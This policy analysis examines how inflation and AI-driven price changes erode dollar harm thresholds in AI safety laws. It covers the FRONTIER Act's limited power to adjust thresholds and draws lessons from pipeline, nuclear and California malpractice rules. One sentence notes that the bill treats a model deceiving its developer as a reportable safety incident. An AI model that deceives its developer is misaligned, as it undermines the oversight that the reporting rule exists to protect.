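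A CPI formula raises a legal amount only when consumer prices rise. If AI kept consumer prices from rising, an indexed $1 billion threshold would stay at $1 billion. If the index fell by 1 percent a year for ten years, the threshold would drop to $904 million. SB 1047's formula would have allowed such a reduction.

The economy could still grow in dollar terms while prices fell. If prices fell 1 percent a year and output per person rose 10 percent a year, nominal GDP would be 2.4 times as large after ten years. A threshold indexed to the CPI would keep 37 percent of its original share of GDP, compared with 41 percent for an unindexed threshold. A legislature that adopted CPI indexing to keep its law from covering ever smaller events would therefore have made the problem slightly worse. It could prevent this by barring decreases in the threshold, but the threshold would still fall far behind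 GDP.

A long fall in the CPI is unlikely because the Federal Reserve aims for 2 percent inflation and would probably cut interest rates if prices began to fall. AI is more likely to change relative prices. Software and legal advice might become much cheaper while rent and home care, which AI helps with less, keep getting more expensive. Economists call part of this Baumol's cost disease. Wages in a sector where productivity grows slowly have to keep up with wages elsewhere, so the sector's prices rise even though the work has not changed. The CPI could then keep rising by 2 percent a year while the things that an attack destroys become cheaper.

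### How much destruction $1 billion buys

The harm threshold is based on the cost of damage, which depends partly on the cost of replacement. If robots make transformers and pumps 5 percent cheaper every year, equipment that costs $1 billion today will cost $599 million in ten years. An attack would then have to destroy 1.67 times as much equipment as today to reach a fixed $1 billion threshold. If the threshold were instead indexed to consumer prices and they rose 2.5 percent a year, it would reach $1.28 billion, and an attack would have to destroy 2.14 times as much.

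In these conditions the drift reverses, and the law gradually covers fewer attacks of a given physical size. A blackout that ruined the same transformers and endangered the same hospitals would cause less damage in dollars because the equipment would be cheaper to replace. The casualty threshold would still cover it if enough people were hurt.

For now, the prices of some equipment are rising instead. Carollo and colleagues found that demand from data centers had pushed up the price of inputs such as memory chips. Bove reports that large technology companies had committed around $650 billion to AI infrastructure for 2026, or about $1 billion every thirteen and a half hours.

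A single data center campus can cost many times the threshold to build. In October 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital put the cost of developing Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana at about $27 billion, which covers buildings, power, cooling and network connections but not the chips. Damage equal to less than 4 percent of that cost would reach $1 billion. An AI-assisted attack that disabled the cooling and ruined the chips might do that much damage without harming the buildings or injuring anyone.

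Individual cyberattacks have already cost more than $1 billion. UnitedHealth Group, a US health insurer, put the 2024 cost of the ransomware attack on its payment subsidiary Change Healthcare at about $3.1 billion. An attack on the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production for weeks in 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a nonprofit that grades cyberattacks by their financial impact, estimated that it cost the British economy £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion).

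It is doubtful that either attack would meet the property threshold in the state laws, even if AI had carried it out in a way the laws cover. Much of the cost was lost business, which may not count as lost property, and in the British case it included lost output at the carmaker's suppliers. If courts count lost earnings, an attack can already reach $1 billion in an ordinary bad year for cybercrime. If they don't, an attack could paralyze a large company for weeks and still fall short of the threshold.

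Digital assets are harder to value than factories or sales. Suppose an attacker deletes an AI model that cost $1 billion to train and the developer has no backup. The developer could claim the original cost, but if better methods and cheaper computing let it train an equally good model for $200 million two years later, a replacement-cost rule would put the loss at $200 million. If the attacker copies the model and leaves the original in place, the developer loses only exclusive control of it. A court would have to decide whether that counts as a loss of property before the size of the threshold mattered.

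## The FRONTIER Act: an agency may raise some thresholds but not the harm threshold

In July 2026, three Republicans and three Democrats in the US House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let a federal official raise some of the dollar amounts in an AI law without a vote in Congress. Those amounts determine which developers the law covers. The harm threshold that defines a catastrophe would stay at more than 50 people or more than $1 billion until Congress amended it.

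The FRONTIER Act would also displace much of the state legislation that uses the same figures. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk, have that work audited or report incidents. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what this clause targets. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, are the bill's two lead sponsors. If the bill passed, the federal $1 billion threshold would probably be the one that mattered, and state officials would have little left to review in their own laws.

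### What the bill counts as a catastrophe, and whom it covers

The harm threshold in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is almost the same as in the three states. The casualties or property damage must come from a single incident, and a fall in share value doesn't count. The implied exchange rate is still $20 million per casualty.

The coverage thresholds are new. A company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It then has to publish a report on each new model and notify the Commerce Department of critical safety incidents. Two higher tiers depend on the company's finances over the preceding 36 months, including its affiliates:

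| | Gross revenue over 36 months | Spending on AI development over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A developer must meet both tests to enter a tier, and the calculation is repeated on the first day of each month. For the large tier, the spending test is usually the harder one to meet. Revenue of $50 million over 36 months is about $1.4 million a month, while $1 billion of spending is nearly $28 million a month. A young company that had earned $100 million and spent $1.5 billion on AI development in three years would be a large developer under the bill but not under the state laws, which require more than $500 million of revenue in one year.

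Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that this auditor checks only whether the developer follows its own framework. A government-licensed organization must also judge whether very large developers' safety practices are good enough.

The harm threshold has more serious consequences in this bill than in the state laws, where it mainly determines which risks a developer has to assess and describe. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Violating such an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Incident reporting depends less on the threshold. *Congress moves at tech pace* points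 out that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require no harm, although one of the three, a model deceiving its developer, counts only if it shows an increase in catastrophic risk.

### How section 3(f) works

Under Section 3(f), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "may by regulation increase" the computing threshold and the revenue and spending thresholds for both tiers. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the under secretary.

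The under secretary must set each threshold at the level that best covers the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk while leaving out the others. The bill requires the under secretary to consider inflation, efficiency gains in algorithms and hardware, changes in the cost of developing models, and the effect on the companies concerned, but it doesn't supply a formula.

At least once every two years, the under secretary must review the thresholds, decide whether an increase is warranted, and publish the decision and its basis on the department's website, even if the decision is against an increase. An increase must go through the ordinary federal procedure of publishing a proposal and inviting comments. It can take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final version appears, and it changes only obligations that arise from then on.

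These steps could take several years. Suppose the bill became law at the start of 2027, the first review took the full two years, and the rulemaking took another year. After the 180 days' notice, the first increase would take effect in the middle of 2030. At 3 percent inflation, prices would have risen by about 11 percent by then. The under secretary could start sooner. They could also make up for the delay, because their task is to find the right level, not to add one year's inflation to the last figure.

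The harm threshold is missing from the list of amounts the under secretary may raise. The list mistakenly refers to definitions by letter, such as (l), (o) and (v), although the bill numbers them from 1 to 22. The letters match the numbers in alphabetical order, since l is the twelfth letter and the twelfth definition is "frontier model". Catastrophic risk is the sixth definition, so it would be (f), which is not on the list. Because the bill names the amounts an official may change, a court would be unlikely to infer a power to change any others.

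The power also allows only increases, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes. Yet the factors the under secretary must consider could justify a change in either direction. Cheaper hardware lets more companies train models above 10^26 operations, which might justify a higher threshold. Better algorithms let a company build an equally dangerous model with fewer operations, which would justify a lower one. The under secretary might be able to undo an earlier increase by repealing the regulation, but only Congress could set the threshold below its original figure.

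The sponsors seem to have done this to reassure smaller companies. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said that tying coverage to large investments in AI research and development would let smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with red tape. An official who could lower the thresholds could remove that protection.

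### What 3 percent inflation would do

If the under secretary raised the financial thresholds in line with 3 percent inflation and Congress left the harm threshold alone, the figures would change as follows.

| | Today | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer, revenue | $50 million | $67 million | $90 million |
| Large developer, AI spending | $1 billion | $1.34 billion | $1.81 billion |
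| Very large developer, revenue | $5 billion | $6.72 billion | $9.03 billion |
| Very large developer, AI spending | $10 billion | $13.4 billion | $18.1 billion |
| Harm threshold | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Harm threshold in today's money | $1 billion | $744 million | $554 million |

The spending threshold for large developers and the harm threshold both start at $1 billion. If the agency raised the spending threshold with inflation, it would be 1.8 times the harm threshold after twenty years. The law would still cover developers of the same real size, but they would have to plan for events little more than half as destructive as today's minimum.

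Inflation would also expand the Secretary's emergency power. A model that threatened $700 million of damage at today's prices, but no casualties, could not justify a suspension. After about twelve years of inflation, the same damage would exceed $1 billion and could justify one. Inflation would also reduce states' power to legislate. Today a state could arguably require developers to disclose how they manage the risk of an $800 million attack, because the bill bars new disclosure duties only for catastrophic risks. In eight years the same attack would cost more than $1 billion, and the bill would block the state's requirement.

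Leaving the harm threshold fixed also complicates the under secretary's task. Inflation is a reason to raise the coverage thresholds, but the under secretary must also cover every developer whose activities present catastrophic risk, and inflation brings milder events into the definition of catastrophic risk. A small developer could come to present such a risk without any change in its size or its model. An under secretary who followed the criteria closely might therefore have to refuse to raise the coverage thresholds even in line with prices.

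This tension would worsen if the under secretary raised the spending threshold in line with the cost of developing AI instead of consumer prices. If that cost doubled every two years, the threshold would rise from $1 billion to $32 billion in ten years. The criteria should prevent such an increase if developers spending much less could still cause a catastrophe, but the bill sets no numerical limit.

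### The June draft: recommendations and an expiry date

A month and a half earlier, Obernolte and Trahan had released a much longer discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), with the same harm threshold of 50 people and $1 billion. The July bill made that threshold harder to reach by requiring the damage to come from a single incident and by excluding share losses from the definition of property.

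The draft based coverage on revenue in the previous calendar year, with thresholds of $50 million for a frontier developer and $500 million for a large one. No official could change either threshold. The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models, would have reviewed the definitions of "frontier developer", "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" every year, starting by January 1, 2028, and recommended updates to Congress.

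The director had to consult academics, companies, public bodies and open-source developers, and consider how easily a company could tell whether the law applied to it. The director did not have to consider inflation or the harm threshold. The director could perhaps have brought up the harm threshold under a separate duty to identify gaps in the agency's legal powers and recommend legislation, although an outdated dollar amount isn't obviously such a gap.

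The draft's transparency section, including the yearly review, would have expired three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. To renew it, legislators would have had to look at the whole text again, including the harm threshold. At 3 percent inflation, $1 billion would still have been worth $915 million by then. The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date, so its harm threshold could lose value for decades. But expiry is a blunt way to get a number reviewed, because the duties themselves would disappear if Congress did nothing.

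### Should an agency be able to change the numbers?

The case for agency power rests partly on expertise. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), an essay on the June draft, argues that federal agencies have spent decades building a capacity for complex rulemaking that no state agency can match. Bullock also thinks the government should start building technical knowledge of AI now, because it cannot do so in days or months once a crisis comes.

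This is a good argument for letting an agency revise the computing threshold, since someone has to work out what a model trained with 10^26 operations can do and how that changes as algorithms improve. It is much weaker for inflation, because adjusting $1 billion takes only the CPI and simple arithmetic. Bullock's examples are hard to reduce to a formula, such as audit standards or the minimum quality of a safety framework.

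Agency power also matters because Congress may not act. Under the June draft, an official could have recommended the same new figure every year without Congress ever adopting it, which is the kind of drift that Galvin and Hacker describe. Section 3(f) lets the agency update some thresholds without a vote in Congress.

But an agency can also fail to act. The under secretary must review the thresholds but "may" raise them, and might meet that duty with a short notice every two years that no increase is warranted. Bullock doubts that the Commerce Department would make AI safety a priority, given Secretary Howard Lutnick's general skepticism about the subject. The LessWrong post predicts that the new office will be unprepared and underpowered. The June draft authorized $100 million a year for the center that would have run its system, while the July bill specifies no amount for the under secretary's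 office. If that office never raised the thresholds, the law would gradually reach smaller developers, which the sponsors wanted to avoid.

Companies may lobby an agency just as they lobby legislators. Keeping the numbers in a statute doesn't prevent this, since California's legislature raised its revenue threshold fivefold in response to opposition. Federal rulemaking at least requires the agency to publish its proposal and take comments. But because the under secretary can only raise the spending threshold, the process favors companies that want it higher. A company just above the threshold could avoid paying for a yearly audit by obtaining an increase, while people who think the threshold is too high could only ask the under secretary not to raise it further.

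The Constitution limits how far Congress can delegate its power to legislate, but courts have long allowed Congress to let officials adjust numbers. In *J. W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the president change tariff rates to match differences in production costs, because Congress had supplied an "intelligible principle" to follow. Section 3(f) would probably pass that test because it specifies the amounts that can be adjusted, the direction of the adjustment and the factors to weigh. Tying the harm threshold to the CPI would leave even less to an official's judgment.

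Courts are less likely to accept powers that an agency infers from general language. Bullock notes that they have become skeptical of broad agency readings and recommends writing important powers into the statute. For example, the under secretary has the power to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, but could not safely use it to make developers measure damage in 2026 dollars. That would in effect index the harm threshold, and a developer's critics could argue that it contradicted the bill's plain figure of $1 billion.

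It is reasonable not to let the department change the harm threshold. The definition of catastrophe determines when the Secretary may shut down a model and when disobeying the Secretary is a crime, so an official who could redefine it could expand the department's powers. This is a strong objection to letting the department lower the threshold, but not to letting it raise the threshold to match inflation, which would keep those powers the same in real terms. Under the bill as written, inflation expands them every year without anyone deciding to do so.

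### Where the bill stands

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, and in September it was listed as pending in Energy and Commerce (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). By then, House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

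As of early December 2026, the FRONTIER Act has not become law. If both chambers haven't passed the bill by the time the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

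## Pipeline and nuclear accidents: older rules that count casualties or dollars

Two older federal rules resemble the AI harm thresholds in that either a number of casualties or a sum of money can trigger them. One determines when a company must report a gas pipeline accident to the government. The other helps determine when those responsible for a nuclear accident give up some of their legal defenses. Regulators set the pipeline amount at $50,000 in 1984 and didn't change it until 2021, when they began raising it with inflation. They set the nuclear amounts in 1968 and have never changed them.

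### Gas pipelines: $5,000, then $50,000

The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), part of the Department of Transportation, regulates gas pipelines. Its current definition of an incident, in the online federal regulations (eCFR, *§ 191.3 Definitions*), covers a release of gas that causes a death or an injury requiring in-patient hospitalization, does at least a set amount of property damage, or involves the unintentional loss of 3 million cubic feet of gas. The operator must then notify the government and file a report.

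The first version of the rule, in January 1970, set the property-damage threshold at $5,000, according to PHMSA's *Pipeline Facility Incident Report Criteria History* (2021). Operators also had to report any leak in which gas caught fire or which forced them to take part of a transmission pipeline out of service. The 1984 revision dropped both triggers and raised the property-damage threshold to $50,000. Consumer prices had risen to about 2.7 times their 1970 level, so adjusting for inflation alone would have raised the threshold to only about $13,400.

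Materials Transportation Bureau's *Transportation of Natural and Other Gas by Pipeline* (1984) explains that the rule's main purpose was to reduce paperwork. Most commenters on the dollar threshold supported $50,000. A few each suggested a different figure, from $5,000 to $25,000. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, wanted the bureau to work out what data it needed before changing the reporting forms. The bureau changed the forms anyway and promised to study its data needs by mid-1985. It did not provide for updating the $50,000 threshold, which by 2019 was worth about $20,500 in 1984 dollars.

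The threshold stayed at $50,000, but the costs that counted toward it changed. In 1984 operators had to include the cost of the gas that escaped. In 2010 PHMSA excluded that cost and added the separate trigger of 3 million cubic feet. At $4 per thousand cubic feet, that much gas is worth $12,000, so a leak of that size that damaged nothing else would have fallen below the old $50,000 threshold but could now require a report. A threshold based on gas volume, like one based on casualties, needs no inflation adjustment.

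### The 2021 revision

PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2021), a rule published that January, raised the amount to $122,000 to make up for inflation since 1984. The agency said higher prices for property, equipment and repairs had forced companies to report incidents they would not have had to report in 1984.

PHMSA expected the change to eliminate 42 reports a year, 28 from local distribution networks and 14 from transmission pipelines. At 12 hours per report, that would save companies 504 hours a year. PHMSA expected 259 reports a year to remain, so the change would eliminate about one report in seven. The effect was much larger among incidents reported only for their cost. One operator, Southwest, found that only 9 percent of its own such incidents since 2010 would have reached $122,000.

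The agency argued that raising the amount had no direct effect on safety, because operators must repair hazardous leaks, respond to emergencies and investigate failures whether or not an event counts as an incident. That argument would be weaker for the AI laws, where the harm threshold also determines which risks a developer must plan for.

The Pipeline Safety Trust, a public interest group, objected that PHMSA needed more information about failures, not less. It warned that fewer reports could make pipelines look safer than they were, and said the industry should not approach its goal of zero incidents by redefining "incident." Another opponent, Theresa Pugh Consulting, pointed out that more people now live near pipelines and that a $50,000 loss can still be serious for whoever suffers it.

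PHMSA replied that a fixed dollar amount also distorts trends, because its real value falls every year. Before it adjusted the reporting rule for inflation, the agency was already adjusting its statistics on "significant incidents", which counted property damage only if total costs reached $50,000 in 1984 dollars.

This answers the objection about trends better than the one about information, because analysts can remove small incidents from a database but can't add unreported ones. PHMSA had asked the public whether an amount that fell in real terms each year might reveal useful information about risks. If large accidents become rarer, regulators may learn more by collecting reports on smaller ones. But that is a reason to choose a lower amount openly rather than let inflation lower it at a pace unrelated to what regulators need to know.

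Some supporters wanted PHMSA to go further. The pipeline company TC Energy proposed $250,000, arguing that labor, materials and permits had made even minor repairs expensive. FreedomWorks, a free-market advocacy group, preferred abolishing the property trigger. The agency refused both requests and said TC Energy had not shown that $250,000 matched repair costs across the industry. An advisory committee of government, industry and public members voted 11 to 2 for the inflation adjustment.

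### One yearly update

The 2021 rule also introduced a formula:

T_r = T_p × (CPI_r / CPI_p)

T_p is the previous amount, and T_r is the revised amount. CPI_r is the average national consumer price index for the latest complete calendar year, and CPI_p is the average for the year on which the previous amount was based. The revised amount applies from July 1 to the following June 30.

Take the update of July 2025. The amount until then was $145,400, based on an average index of 304.702 for 2023. The average for 2024 was 313.689, so

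$145,400 × (313.689 / 304.702) = $149,688

which PHMSA published as $149,700. Average prices rose by about 2.6 percent in 2025, so the formula gives about $153,600 for the year that began in July 2026.

Officials know the previous year's index by July, but they would not have known it on January 1, the date used in SB 1047. The next update also makes up for a missed one, because the formula compares the latest year with the year used for the previous amount. If officials skipped 2027, the 2028 update would cover two years of inflation.

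The formula carries forward any error in the starting amount. Adjusting $50,000 by the yearly average price indexes for 1984 and 2019 gives about $123,000. The starting amount was slightly lower, so every amount since 2021 has been a little under 1 percent too low. The missing price index for October 2025 caused little difficulty because the formula averages the monthly figures that the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes, and eleven months work nearly as well as twelve.

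The printed regulation, however, still gave $122,000 in August 2026 and referred readers to PHMSA's website for later adjustments. Anyone who relied on the printed number would have used a threshold about a fifth too low. State pipeline regulators had suggested writing "$50,000 or more as measured in 1984 dollars" into the rule. That wording would never need amending and would at least make clear to readers that they had to calculate the current figure.

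### Oil and other liquid pipelines are still at $50,000

PHMSA has a separate reporting rule for pipelines that carry oil, fuel and other hazardous liquids. The amount of property damage that triggers a report rose from $1,000 in 1969 to $5,000 in 1981 and $50,000 in 1994. In 2020 the agency proposed indexing both this threshold and the one for gas pipelines, but it finalized only the gas rule.

It tried again in July 2025 with PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2025), a "direct final rule", which is a quick procedure for changes that an agency expects nobody to oppose. The Pipeline Safety Trust and the Environmental Defense Fund opposed it, partly because it would reduce the data available to the public. A second notice, also titled *Pipeline Safety* (2025), withdrew the rule on October 2. The agency started over in April 2026 with an ordinary proposal, PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2026).

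The outcome makes little difference. PHMSA estimates that about five of the more than 370 reports filed each year would no longer be necessary, saving companies a total of $5,235 a year. The spills in those five reports averaged less than four gallons. Operators must already report any fire, explosion, death or hospitalization, and most spills of five gallons or more, which leaves few accidents that are reportable only because of the amount of property damage.

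The state AI laws have no such backup for events without casualties, so a change in the real value of $1 billion affects all of those events near the threshold. PHMSA could count the reports that inflation had added because companies file hundreds every year. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, so the number of events that might be affected is unknown.

### When a nuclear accident is "extraordinary"

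The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 governs who pays after a nuclear accident in the United States. In 1966 Congress added a category called an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides that an accident is one, the reactor's operator and others covered by the Act give up certain defenses in court, such as the argument that they were not at fault. Victims must still prove that they suffered harm and that the accident caused it.

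eCFR's *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences* sets out the test. The NRC must first find that a substantial amount of radiation or radioactive material got beyond the site. One way to meet this condition is a projected whole-body dose of more than 20 rem, a unit of radiation dose, to at least one person offsite. The commission must then find substantial damage offsite, in any of these forms:

- death or hospitalization of at least five people within 30 days, with clinical evidence of physical injury from the accident;
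- damage of at least $2.5 million to one person or company, or at least $5 million in total;
- damage of at least $5,000 to each of 50 or more people or companies, and at least $1 million in total.

The last form covers accidents that spread modest losses among many victims. An accident that cost 200 households $6,000 each would meet it because the losses would total $1.2 million, even though that is far below $5 million.

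These amounts date from October 31, 1968, and the regulation lists no amendment to them since, although the commission has revised neighboring sections, most recently in 2007. The consumer price index was 35.1 in October 1968 and is about 337 now, so prices are 9.6 times as high. Adjusted for inflation, the $5 million total would be about $48 million, the $2.5 million for a single victim $24 million, the $1 million for widespread losses $9.6 million, and the $5,000 minimum per victim $48,000.

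The rule also defines damage more fully than the AI laws do. Its definition includes the cost of making property usable again, the loss of its use in the meantime, and money lost through protective measures such as evacuation. If a hospital had to close, its loss would clearly count under this rule, but it is doubtful whether it would count under the state AI laws.

### Three Mile Island

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, two public interest groups asked the NRC, on behalf of five local residents, to declare the accident extraordinary. They also asked it to revise the criteria, whatever it decided about the accident. The commission ruled in April 1980 that the accident did not qualify.

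The accident failed the test because too little radiation reached the public. The highest estimated dose offsite was around 0.1 rem, against the 20 rem in the test. The losses were large enough. By 2000 insurers and others had paid more than $70 million in damages and expenses, mostly for the evacuation, according to NRC's *Criteria for an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (2000). That would have exceeded the $5 million threshold even with indexing, since $5 million in 1968 was equivalent to only about $25 million in 2000.

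The release requirement therefore limits inflation's effect on the rule, because an accident can't qualify on cost alone, however little $5 million buys. The AI laws also require the incident to be of a listed kind, but this condition concerns how the harm comes about, not how severe it is, so a minor cyberattack and a devastating one can both meet it.

The residents' second request led to a 1985 proposal to stop using dollar amounts. After Three Mile Island, the commission had found it hard to estimate lost business and lower property values quickly. Two of the proposal's three options would have replaced dollar amounts with effects that officials could measure sooner, including the number of people evacuated and the number who had lost their jobs. The third would have used only radiation doses and contamination. Inflation also would not have affected a count of evacuees, though that was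 not the reason for the proposal.

Utilities and their lawyers opposed the change. They argued that some of the new radiation limits were too low and that Congress had meant the rule only for serious accidents. The NRC gave the proposal a low priority and withdrew it in October 2000, 21 years after the petition. By then, it believed that experts could estimate the costs in time.

In the same decision the commission concluded that lowering the thresholds was not appropriate. By then inflation had reduced the real value of the dollar amounts by about four fifths. The notice discusses radiation doses, the intent of Congress and the difficulty of estimating damage, but not inflation.

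### Price-Anderson limits rise every five years

Another set of dollar amounts under the same law has kept up with prices. If an accident costs more than the reactor's private insurance covers, the operators of all large US reactors must contribute to a common fund. Amendments in 1988 set the maximum contribution at $63 million per reactor for each accident and required the NRC to adjust it for consumer prices at least once every five years. The NRC raised it to about $131 million in 2018 and about $158 million in 2023.

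The maximum contribution from one reactor loses some real value between adjustments, which happen every five years. The last increase was about 21 percent, so just before it took effect, the old maximum had lost about 17 percent of its real value. Each adjustment makes up the whole loss, but the dollar amounts in the test for an extraordinary occurrence keep losing value. The $5 million total in that test was about 8 percent of the maximum contribution in 1988 and is about 3 percent now.

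The difference comes from the law Congress wrote, which requires the NRC to adjust the contributions and specifies how. For extraordinary occurrences, the law requires only "substantial" damage and lets the commission define that term. The NRC could update its dollar amounts by regulation at any time but is not required to.

No one has had much reason to ask for a change to the nuclear threshold. Gas companies had to file extra reports every year because of inflation, so their trade associations petitioned for a higher reporting threshold. A lower damage threshold would hurt reactor operators only after a major release of radiation, and it would help the victims.

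### What the rules imply about a casualty

A single death or hospitalization triggers either pipeline rule, so each rule's implied exchange rate between casualties and dollars equals its property damage threshold. The nuclear rule requires five casualties and has three dollar amounts, so it implies three rates.

| Rule | Rate when set | Same rate in late-2026 dollars | Rate now |
|---|---|---|---|
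| Gas pipelines, 1984 | $50,000 | $162,000 | about $153,600 |
| Liquid pipelines, 1994 | $50,000 | $114,000 | $50,000 (April 2026) |
| Nuclear, total damage, 1968 | $1 million | $9.6 million | $1 million |
| Nuclear, damage to one victim, 1968 | $500,000 | $4.8 million | $500,000 |
| Nuclear, damage to 50 or more victims, 1968 | $200,000 | $1.9 million | $200,000 |

The rate for gas pipelines is within about 5 percent of its 1984 value, and most of the gap comes from the formula's use of last year's prices. The nuclear rates have lost almost 90 percent of their value. If the $20 million rate in the AI laws eroded as much, it would be worth about $2 million per casualty in today's money.

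These reporting thresholds are a poor guide to how regulators value a life. For 2025, the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life was $14.2 million, about 95 times the amount at which its pipeline agency required a report. The two figures are compatible because a report takes only 12 hours, so the government can reasonably require one after every death and also after a fairly low-cost accident. An AI law that treats only the worst events as catastrophes needs far higher thresholds for both deaths and dollars. Its $1 billion threshold is 200 times the largest nuclear amount and more than 6,000 times the gas pipeline amount.

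The nuclear rates are even harder to interpret because the casualty threshold may never matter. Radiation can cause cancer decades later, but the rule counts only people who die or enter a hospital within 30 days. The NRC concluded in 2000 that damage would probably reach $5 million before five people met that condition, and that it was very unlikely ever to rely on the casualty threshold alone.

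Medical practice can also change the meaning of a casualty count. Hospitals now treat many injuries without admitting the patient, so an injury that would have triggered a pipeline report in 1984 might not trigger one today. The AI laws avoid this problem by counting serious injuries whether or not the victims are admitted to a hospital.

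## California's malpractice cap: 47 years without an update

Agencies set the pipeline and nuclear amounts and could have changed them by regulation, but California's malpractice cap was in a statute that only legislators or voters could change. The legislature passed the Medical Injury Compensation Reform Act (MICRA) in 1975, capping malpractice damages for pain, suffering and other noneconomic losses at $250,000. It did not limit compensation for medical bills or lost earnings. The cap had no inflation adjustment and stayed the same for 47 years.

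Governor Jerry Brown had called a special session because many doctors could no longer afford malpractice insurance. Insurers told doctors in Los Angeles that their costs would rise fivefold, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. A cap on the least predictable part of jury awards would make claims cheaper and premiums easier to set.

### What $250,000 was worth by 2022

The national consumer price index averaged 53.8 in 1975 and 292.7 in 2022, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Consumer Price Index*. An indexed cap would have reached

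$250,000 × (292.7 / 53.8) = $1.36 million

and the actual cap was worth

$250,000 × (53.8 / 292.7) = $46,000 in 1975 dollars

After 47 years without an update, the cap had lost 82 percent of its real value, measured by national prices. Prices rose faster in California. Based on the California Department of Industrial Relations' *California Consumer Price Index (1955-2026)* (2026), a cap adjusted for inflation would have been $1.53 million, and the actual cap was worth $41,000 in 1975 dollars.

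Meanwhile, suing became more expensive. Jessica Chan won $1 million in noneconomic damages after her mother died of internal bleeding following heart surgery, but the trial court cut that sum to $250,000. Her net award was $321,562 (Banke 2015, *Chan v. Curran*). Her lawyers had incurred about $103,000 in costs and did work worth about $450,000 at hourly rates, but MICRA also limited their fee to a share of the award. In declarations submitted by Chan's side, other lawyers said they turned away between half and more than 90 percent of claims that looked valid. They were especially wary of cases involving elderly or unemployed patients, who had few lost earnings to claim. The fixed cap probably kept some of these patients from suing at all. The doctor did not contest Chan's evidence on inflation and rising legal costs.

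### Who gained from the delay

Doctors, hospitals and their insurers gained as the cap's real value fell. The government also gained, because it buys a lot of health care. In *Proposition 46*, California's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office estimated in 2014 that restoring the cap's value would cost state and local governments between tens of millions and several hundred million dollars a year.

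The losers were future patients, who could not have known that they would need a higher cap. Trial lawyers were the organized group closest to these patients but had different interests. RAND's *Changing the Medical Malpractice Dispute Process* estimates that the cap alone would have reduced lawyers' fees in the trials studied by 30 percent, while MICRA's fee limits alone would have reduced them by 46 percent. In 1987, lobbyists and legislators negotiated a truce, later known as the "napkin deal", at a Sacramento restaurant. It let lawyers keep a larger share of awards and left the $250,000 cap unchanged. The Los Angeles Times' *Dubious Deal* (1988) questioned whether the agreement adequately protected the public.

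The medical side could keep the cap unchanged just by blocking each new bill. Galvin and Hacker describe this advantage in their work on policy drift.

### The courts decline to index the cap

Plaintiffs also asked judges to correct for inflation. A jury awarded Holly Stinnett $6 million in noneconomic damages for her husband's death, and the trial court reduced it to $250,000. Stinnett argued that the cap had lost so much value that it no longer had a rational basis. In *Stinnett v. Tam* (Gomes, 2011), a state appeals court rejected her argument, writing that the statute "does not address purchasing power". The court reasoned that the statute set the same dollar limit for every plaintiff, and that a preference for an indexed law did not make the existing one unconstitutional.

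Dioresly Lora, who suffered severe brain damage at 24 while in hospital for asthma, made a narrower argument, asking the trial judge to interpret the $250,000 cap as a sum in 1975 dollars. The judge replied, "I regrettably agree with your position", but said only the legislature could make the change. The California Court of Appeal upheld the reduction of her damages in *Lora v. Lancaster Hospital Corp* (2015) without ruling on that interpretation, because Lora's lawyers had left it out of their briefs.

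### Proposition 46

Trial lawyers tried and failed to reach a deal with the medical industry in 2013, according to an article on the campaign group Consumer Watchdog's website. They then backed Proposition 46, a ballot measure that would have raised the cap to $1.1 million in 2015 and adjusted it for inflation every year.

In February 2014, state Senate leader Darrell Steinberg tried to head off the fight with a one-sentence bill declaring an intention to bring the parties together, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New bill brings medical malpractice fight to the Legislature* (2014). The bill died without a hearing on any specific figure. By then, opponents of the ballot measure to raise the cap had raised about $33 million and supporters $1.7 million, according to California Healthline's *Planned Ballot Measure Would Raise State’s Medical Malpractice Cap*.

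The money against Proposition 46 came largely from those who would have paid the higher awards. The malpractice insurers Norcal and The Doctors Company gave $11.0 million and $10.5 million, according to *November 2014 General Election*, from the state's campaign finance regulator, the FPPC. Each sum was more than twice what the ten largest supporters gave together. In *What Prop. 46 Would Fix*, the law professors Engstrom, Rabin and Mello remarked that an ordinary inflation adjustment had rarely caused such a bitter dispute.

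Voters rejected Proposition 46 by 66.8 to 33.2 percent. The result is weak evidence of what they thought about indexing, because the measure would also have required hospitals to test doctors for drugs and alcohol, and doctors to check a state database before prescribing certain drugs. Someone who favored a higher cap could have voted no because of either requirement.
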